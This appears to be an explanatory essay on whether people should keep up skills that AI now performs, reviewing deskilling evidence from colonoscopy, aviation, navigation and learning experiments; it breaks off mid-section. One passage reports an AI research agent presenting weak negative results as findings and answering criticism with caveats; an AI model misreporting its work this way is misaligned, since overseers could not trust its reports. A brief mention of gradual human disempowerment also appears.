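# Human dependence on automated systems, and whether people should stop improving their own abilities

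## What is being decided, and the case for stopping

People and institutions depend on an automated system when they can no longer do its task acceptably without it. Worry about this kind of dependence is much older than computers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, cites Plato, who condemned writing because he thought it would weaken memory. It also cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described how industrial automation ironically leaves people the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that would have prepared them.

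Generative AI, which writes text and code on request, has raised the same worry about desk work. By late 2025, 21% of US workers told the Pew Research Center that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

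Most of these people have already decided whether to use the machine. They still have to decide whether to keep practising, teaching and improving an ability that the machine can now use for them.

### Four terms

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a map or an AI system, to do mental work. Margondai and colleagues recount a trade-off that Risko and Gilbert described in 2016, in which offloading improves performance on the task in hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever the person hands over. People also tend to decide when to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities, which makes it harder to judge which skills they can do without.

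Deskilling is the loss of an existing ability after a machine takes over the task. For example, a driver who once knew the city well might get lost without satellite navigation after using it for ten years.

That driver's daughter, who has had navigation on her phone since her first lesson, never learned the routes. This is never-skilling, which means failing to acquire an ability because a machine did the task during the learning period. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), which discusses medical training, adds a third failure, mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed ability that seems sound.

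Father and daughter are both dependent if neither can get across town when the phone dies. The definition includes the word "acceptably" because the acceptable error rate varies by task. Someone who leaves the shopping list at home and forgets the mustard has still done the shopping, so offloading has not made them dependent. A pharmacist who filled prescriptions from memory with the same error rate would lose their licence. To find out whether someone is dependent, one has to compare their unassisted performance (how well they do the task with the machine switched off) with the standard required for the task.

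### What stopping means, and who decides

"People should stop improving their abilities" can mean that they stop maintaining the abilities they have, which can happen without anyone deciding it. For example, one Anthropic employee told the company, for its report *When AI builds itself*, that they had not written any code for about five months.

Stopping can also mean no longer teaching the ability to newcomers. This is easy to miss, because the people who already have the skill keep using it, and the shortage appears only when they retire.

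Stopping can also mean that people keep and teach what they know but no longer try to get beyond it. Mathematics has a recent example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every deduction. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

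So mathematics has advanced, but people do not yet fully understand the advance. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has started to close that gap with a draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems and describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians who accepted the certificate but did not write the guide would have stopped in this last sense, even if they all kept their existing skills.

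The answer also depends on who is deciding. An individual who forgets long division can rely on other people who remember it. A profession that loses a skill has fewer people to turn to, because its members are the ones everyone else relies on. A society that loses an ability can turn only to other countries or old textbooks.

Firms are an awkward case between the individual and society because they can stop teaching without meaning to. *Adeus, código júnior?* (Exame, 2026) reports an internal Anthropic study from October 2026 in which the junior share of the company's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Total technical hiring still grew, and one AI company is weak evidence about firms in general. But a firm that hires few beginners depends on others to keep training its future experts.

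### The argument at its strongest

When a machine does a task better than any person, cheaply and almost whenever anyone wants it, a person who practises that task is learning to produce a worse version of what is already available. They could spend the same time on a skill that no machine has, or with their children. On this view, an ability is a means to a result, and someone who can get the result another way has little reason to keep the ability.

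History gives this some support. Few drivers miss reading paper maps, and hardly anyone thinks literacy has made people stupider. Calculators are the case with the most data. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 classroom studies and Ellington (2003) pooled 54, and both reviews found that pupils who used calculators improved at calculation and problem-solving. Benge and Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found less cognitive impairment among those who used more technology. Margondai and colleagues cite all of this against the fear that AI will erode thinking.

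This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The calculator studies concern pupils who kept their skills, so they show that offloading can be harmless, but the argument for stopping needs evidence that losing a skill is harmless. The finding about older adults is a correlation, and people whose minds are failing may well give up their devices. The lost skills that people remember as unmissed are also a biased sample, because they are the ones whose replacements turned out to be reliable. Margondai and colleagues add that earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left users to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI does the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems right.

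The time that practice takes is easier to see. Practicing a single ability for one hour a week, over 46 working weeks a year and a 40-year career, takes 1,840 hours, or about one full working year. Someone who wants to keep up ten abilities needs a very good reason, and the chance that they might be useful someday is probably not enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose work Margondai and colleagues review, pooled 106 experiments and found that a person and a machine together did better than the person alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the pair did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.23. When the AI was the stronger partner, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, whereas when the person was stronger, the pair beat the person by 0.46. Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar among physicians. On a test of diagnostic reasoning, physicians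 with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model by itself.

Some of these findings support stopping. If people worsen the results of a stronger machine, their half-kept skill may be worse than useless in that job. But pairs did better than both partners only where people were still better than the machine, and people who let their skill lapse would lose that gain. The numbers should all be treated with caution, because most of the experiments used simple classification software from before today's models, and results varied enormously between experiments.

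### How far machines lead

The case for stopping depends on machines that are better than people, and there are more of them in 2026 than there used to be. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company is reporting on its own product, and it concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The percentage doesn't measure skill either, since engineers still set the goals and direct the work.

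A better guide to skill is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. The model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached an average speedup of about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The Riemann proof is more impressive than any benchmark score, although a mathematician worked on it with the model.

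Medicine is less clear-cut. Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, compared with 36% for general practitioners and internists working alone with reference materials, according to UA.News in *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The researchers did not include the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such cases.

These results contrast with an experiment from the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to an agent, an AI system that works through a task by itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, after spending months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would and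 rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it failed on judgement. It tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and answered criticism by adding caveats when it should have changed course. It also stopped with more than half its budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken.

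Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

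Freelance work looks much the same. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. El País reports in *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* that Claude Fable 5.2 matched the professional on 41.25% of 240 projects in November 2026, compared with 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5. A client would still reject more than half of the newer model's work, but its pass rate is almost double the older model's.

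It would therefore be rash to plan a career around what machines cannot do this year. They may also be getting better at judging what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because the test used only moments when the researcher was known to have made a mistake, and another copy of Claude did the judging, the figures are better evidence of the trend than of whether models or researchers have better judgement.

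The case for stopping is currently strong for well-defined tasks whose results someone can easily check. It is much weaker for deciding which problem to work on or whether an answer is good enough. It also does not settle whether a person who no longer does a task can still tell when the machine has done it badly.

### The questions to answer

A machine's lead over people therefore isn't enough to decide whether they should stop improving an ability. Anyone deciding about a particular ability needs to answer these questions, roughly in this order. If experienced people keep the ability and learners still acquire it, there is no loss of ability to weigh.

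1. Do people who already have the ability lose it once a machine takes over, as a study of Polish colonoscopy specialists that Lenharo describes suggests?
2. Do newcomers acquire it if a machine helps them while they learn?
3. What does the lapse cost when the machine breaks down, or makes a mistake that nobody notices?
4. Does getting better at the task still pay, in wages or in output, when the machine is better at it?
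5. Are there reasons to improve that would hold even if the skill were of no use to anyone?
6. Could many lapses, each sensible taken singly, add up to a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment?
7. Which abilities are worth keeping after all that, who should keep them, and how much practice does it take?

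## Testing whether experienced people lose an ability

A test for deskilling has to compare how well experienced people perform without the machine with how well they would perform now if it had never been introduced. Nobody can observe that second level of performance, so researchers use a substitute for it, and most disputes about deskilling are about whether the substitute was a fair comparison.

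### What to compare people with

The easiest comparison is with the same people's past performance. In a before-and-after study, researchers measure people's unassisted performance before the machine is introduced and again after they have used it for a while. Differences in talent cancel out because the same people are measured both times. But anything else that changed in the meantime can be mistaken for the machine's effect. If a hospital gets busier the same winter it buys the software and its doctors do worse, researchers can't tell from the figures whether the doctors were tired or had lost skill. People who happened to do unusually well the first time will also tend to do worse the second time, with or without a machine, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

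In a three-phase study, people work unaided, then with the machine, then unaided again. This design is good at finding lasting damage but can miss a temporary loss, because people start practising again as soon as the machine is removed and may recover the skill before researchers have collected enough cases to detect the loss. It also doesn't control for changes that would have happened without the machine. Young doctors, for example, improve over two years anyway, which could hide a loss.

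Researchers can control for drift by assigning people at random. Suppose forty specialists have used a machine for a year. Twenty, chosen at random, stop using it in January, and the rest continue until June, when all forty take the same unaided test. A busy winter affects both groups alike, so if the January group does better, the likely reason is its five months of unaided practice. This design, called randomised withdrawal, shows whether returning to unaided work restores any ability. It cannot show how much ability the forty had lost since they began using the machine, because none of them went without it. To measure that, researchers have to assign people at random before introducing the machine and keep some of them off it from the start.

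Most of the evidence on experienced people and AI comes from colonoscopy, and none of the researchers below assigned doctors by lot.

### A fall in detection, and what else changed

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera along the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Detection software marks possible growths on the camera's picture as the doctor works.

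*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) started the argument. Four Polish centres had installed detection software at the end of 2021 for a separate trial. The date of the appointment decided whether the software was on, so doctors who used AI on some days worked without it on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly three months before installation with those from three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre so that the doctors could get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

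Before the software arrived, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the software off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

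The patients had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the four centres went from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. The new patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas, so the higher share of men should have raised detection. The lower age should have reduced it, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients of 60 or over. The adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it would miss a shift from 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. It also could not account well for the reasons for referral, which were unknown for more than a third of the patients.

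The study had no control group of centres that never installed the software, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the new patients. The closest substitute is the colonoscopies that the centres did with the software on, which had a detection rate of 25.3% (186 of 734). This is odd, because an earlier pooling of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, and here the assisted rate was lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials overstated the software's benefit, because the unaided doctors in them may already have been deskilled. The figures also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the winter patients had fewer adenomas to find.

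Outside experts had other objections. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), thought the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. This is a serious gap, because a rushed doctor finds less. She also found it unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to unaided colonoscopy.

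The fall was also very uneven. The five women endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The centre with the highest rate beforehand, 39.7%, lost 12 points. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, in which people and centres that start unusually high end up near everyone else. Budzyń and colleagues accept that it may explain part of the fall at the better centres.

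Margondai and colleagues think the study's other outcomes are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Their point is fair but not strong, because doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, so even a sizeable fall could have gone unnoticed.

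### A lost skill or a changed habit

Even if the fall was real and the software caused it, the doctors might still have the skill and have stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who work with AI become less focused when it is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the picture when they had detection software. Osmani's doubt about the three months also points to a change of habit.

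Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably in a letter to the journal, which they gave the same title as the Polish paper. They call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts, such as making sure that they expose the whole bowel wall. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is missing or wrong, and that hospitals should audit performance with and without AI separately. Such audits are a good idea whether or not their interpretation is right. But if attention had moved to something more useful, we would hope to see an improvement somewhere, and the Polish figures don't show one.

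Whether a doctor has lost the habit of searching or the skill to do it matters mostly for the remedy. The habit should return soon after a reminder, while a lost skill requires retraining. The difference doesn't matter to a patient examined while the software is off.

In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for properly controlled trials. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) similarly classed the finding as a signal that still needs testing. The paper itself calls for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. Such a trial would measure effects of one period that linger into the next, which statisticians usually try to eliminate.

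### Studies that found no loss

The best evidence against a lasting loss comes from a trial in Norway. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the three-phase trial, in which 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Each aimed to do at least 100 before using the software, 100 with it and 100 after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which, unlike counting adenomas, needs no laboratory result.

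Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. They found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of the six had a higher detection rate at the end than at the start, and the other three had a lower one.

The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% before the software to 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Most of the gain from the first phase to the last disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). Three of these doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The two unaided phases were also well over a year apart on average, so ordinary learning might have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report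 that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies without it, but the study included only six endoscopists.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed no deskilling at either level of experience, but their results for the experienced doctors don't rule it out. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The first-phase rate of 28.3% is equivalent to odds of 0.395. Multiplying those odds by the lower limit of 0.76 gives 0.300, or a rate of 23.1%, and the upper limit gives 30.7%. The true rate after the software was removed could therefore plausibly have been anywhere from about 5 points lower to 2 points higher than in the first phase.

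The same conversion works for the Polish figures:

| Study | Unaided rate before AI | Best estimate after AI | Plausible range after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 21.5% | 17% to 26% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.9% | 23% to 31% |

(The best estimates differ a little from the raw rates because they come from statistical models.)

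The Norwegian result only just rules out a fall as large as the Polish best estimate, and a fall of 3 or 4 points would fit both studies. On a logarithmic scale, the two odds ratios differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 usually required for a significant difference. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review of methods for finding early bowel cancer, describes the studies of deskilling as inconsistent, which is a stronger word than these results justify.

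The true effects might also differ. When the researchers measured them, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on AI. It did not improve their detection while they had it, and the researchers think that some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively.

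The experienced Norwegians' detection rate fell slightly, from 28.3% to 27.2%, but this may have little to do with skill. The odds ratio of 0.93 is not adjusted for changes in their patients. By the last phase, they were seeing fewer people who had come for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and such patients are much more likely to have another polyp. Applying each group's average detection rate to the new mix of referrals gives a fall of about half a percentage point, roughly half the observed fall.

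If a loss appears only while doctors are still using the software, researchers should look for it in a clinic where doctors work both with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a clinic in Japan where half of the examination units had the software. They analysed 4,712 patients from January 2021 to December 2023, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, and tracked how detection changed over time. In unaided colonoscopies, detection improved among endoscopists whose rate had been at least 25% before the software arrived, and did not change significantly among those who had started lower.

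Three years without a decline is reassuring and counts against the idea that doctors lose skill whenever they use AI on other days. But the doctors also gained experience in that time, and no comparable group went without AI to show how much they would have improved anyway. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but notes that it comes from one hospital and that the software's developers were on the research team.

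The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the colonoscopies without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. Its explanation is that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The patients examined without AI may also have been sicker in some way that the matching missed. Because the comparison is between having the software on and having it off, it is not evidence that anyone lost an unaided skill. But it does show a weakness in the detection rate, the measure that almost everyone uses. A tiny, harmless adenoma counts for as much as a large one, so a steady rate doesn't prove that doctors are searching as well as they used to.

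### How many procedures a test needs

A study can easily be too small to find a loss that matters. When researchers compare two percentages, the standard formula for the number of procedures they need in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the detection rate before and p₂ the rate after. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (its power). For a fall from 28% to 23%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0025 = 1,188, so a study needs about 1,200 procedures in each period. Detecting a fall half that size takes about four times as many, or about 4,900.

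Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group of doctors to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The sample-size formula gives about 1,375. Their figure is half that, perhaps because someone mistook the number needed in each phase for the total across two phases. With 688 per phase, the trial had about a 50% chance of detecting that rise. They later raised the total to 5,000 colonoscopies and put the power at 87%, but if those are spread evenly over three phases and two groups, the power is closer to 60%.

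The error did less damage than it might have because the experienced doctors did more than their share of the colonoscopies. They did over 1,000 in each phase, which gave the trial about a 75% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 23%. The less experienced doctors did 678 in the first phase and 476 in the last, so the chance of detecting a five-point fall among them was about 45%. The trial's failure to find a fall in that group is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

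The Polish study had about a 60% chance of detecting a five-point fall. In a study of that size, only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to be too large. The true fall in Poland, if there was one, was probably smaller than 6 points.

All these figures are optimistic because the formula treats colonoscopies as independent. Doctors have good and bad months, which may not average out with only six doctors. If these swings make up just half a percent of the total variation, a study in which six doctors each do 200 colonoscopies per period needs roughly twice as many procedures as the formula gives.

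Hospitals therefore can't test individual doctors by counting adenomas. The busiest doctor in the Norwegian trial did 325 colonoscopies in a phase, about a quarter of the number the formula gives. A hospital could pool its results with others, or it could show every doctor the same recorded colonoscopies, containing polyps at known positions, and count how many each doctor spots. Recordings wouldn't test whether a doctor can steer the camera to the right place, but they would remove the differences between patients that make the Polish study hard to interpret.

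### Which abilities fade

Airlines already use flight simulators to test people on identical tasks. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied the level of automation, from automatic flight to flying by hand with the basic instruments. They counted how often the pilots made significant errors in speed, altitude or course.

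Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots had lost proficiency in some of the cognitive skills of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, while other skills remained relatively intact. Margondai and colleagues similarly report that pilots kept their physical flying skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The sample of sixteen pilots was small, and without earlier tests of the same people, it is impossible to tell exactly how much skill each had lost. The study is therefore better evidence of which skills decline than of how quickly they decline.

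People also lose skills when they stop practising altogether. Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of such people in 1998 and found that losses grew with the time since they last practised, and were greater for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. The Polish doctors still did hundreds of unaided colonoscopies between them after the software arrived, so we would expect them to lose less skill, and more slowly, than people who had stopped completely.

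The results from Poland are consistent with this pattern. Doctors still reached the far end of the large bowel in about 99% of patients, so they could clearly still handle the instrument. The software doesn't steer it, so they had kept practising that skill every day. Any loss was in searching the picture for growths, which the software had taken over. To predict which of their own skills will fade, people could start by asking which part of the task they no longer do, and whether that part is mostly thinking or mostly movement.

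Navigation is an everyday example. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. This fits the idea that finding one's way is a cognitive skill that needs practice. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use satellite navigation, and people may have used it more because their sense of direction was already starting to fail.

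Benge and Scullin found that older adults who use more technology have less cognitive impairment. They interpret this as support for a "technological reserve", in which using technology helps to protect the mind, over the fear of "digital dementia". Like the navigation study, theirs found only a correlation, and it concerns general cognitive impairment rather than the loss of a particular skill. A retired driver can lose the ability to cross the city without a phone and still do well on a test for dementia. But the finding does count against the idea that losing one skill to a machine weakens the rest of the mind.

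### Why people's own confidence is weak evidence

People are poor judges of their own performance, especially when a machine has contributed to it, so asking them whether they have lost a skill is not a good substitute for these tests, though it would be much cheaper. Many US physicians say in surveys that they worry about losing skills, and they may be right to worry.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. By the last survey, 22 of the 23 participants were using AI every day. Each survey included four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, which participants could use ChatGPT to solve. The hardest asked for the best solution within a set of constraints, and just under half of the answers were correct. Participants' confidence in their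 answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

The study can't show that anyone lost a skill. The researchers never tested participants without AI and had no control group, and the sample changed from 21 people to 36 to 23. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is also uncertain, because they asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they thought their answer was right, while the accuracy figure may include everyone who answered. But if the gap is anywhere near the reported size, people's confidence in their answers is a poor substitute for a test.

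There is reason to expect the same of experienced professionals, because people learn how good they are at something by doing it and seeing the results. A doctor who uses the software for every patient sees only how well she does with it. If she thinks she could still manage without it, she is probably remembering how well she managed before it came. A doctor who is convinced that she has lost her skill has no better evidence. Neither will know until someone measures her results with the software off.

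## Testing whether learners gain an ability when a machine helps

Beginners have no earlier performance to compare with, so a test for never-skilling has to compare people who learned with the machine to similar people who learned without it. Researchers can usually choose at random who gets the machine, which nobody did in the colonoscopy studies. This makes the evidence on learners stronger than the evidence on experienced doctors, and some of it is encouraging.

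### Switching the machine off

If two pupils hand in the same page of correct algebra and one had a chatbot's help, the teacher can't tell from the page which pupil can do algebra. Psychologists separate performance, which is how well someone does a task while practising it, from learning, which is the change that remains after a delay and in new conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that either can improve without the other. Practice that feels hard often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly. Pupils learn a rule partly by having to recall it or find their own mistakes, so a machine that does the recalling and checking may reduce how much they learn.

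When learners use the machine during a test, their scores reflect both their own skill and what Kevin Crowston, an information scientist who spoke to Lenharo, calls "borrowing skills from the AI". To measure only the learners' own skill, researchers have to test them without the machine.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, got an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

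The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The difference was statistically significant, but with 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

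The assistant didn't save much time in return. Its users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help people finish. Four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, using the assistant did the most harm to the skill people need to check an assistant's work.

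Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
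| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. Because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, this gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked for explanations may be the ones who would have learned anyway. The 86% also comes from only two people.

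### Solving problems and giving up

Larger experiments also found a loss, though it was smaller in the most careful comparison. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each trial, one group worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and the group had three more problems to solve alone. The control group did every problem without AI. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

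These are the results for the last three problems:

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too big. Liu and colleagues dropped everyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all. This cut 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because people in that group who couldn't do fractions could still get the answers from GPT-5. To fix this, the researchers repeated the trial and dropped people based on a pretest that everyone took without help. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping became small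 enough to be due to chance.

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so giving up explains part of those 6 points. But the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted, about 79% compared with about 83% for the control group.

The trials also can't show that AI damaged anyone's ability. Participants had presumably studied fractions at school and are unlikely to have forgotten them after fifteen minutes with a chatbot. More likely, the control group warmed up by doing a dozen problems and the AI group didn't. Missing that practice is still a problem for someone who is learning. The skipping is harder to interpret, because participants received the same fee whatever they answered. Someone who loses a helper halfway through a dull task and gains nothing by continuing may behave differently from a student with an exam to pass.

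In the trial with a pretest, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without the assistant. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. This looks similar to the pattern among the programmers.

However, the 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Both groups had practised without help, so practice can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that more able or more motivated people turned the help down. The same kind of selection could explain why people who asked for hints did well. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was three easy problems, which measure ability crudely and motivation even less well.

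### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that hints

To avoid this problem, researchers have to assign the kind of help at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

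During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. The rest had a version of the same chatbot instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes.

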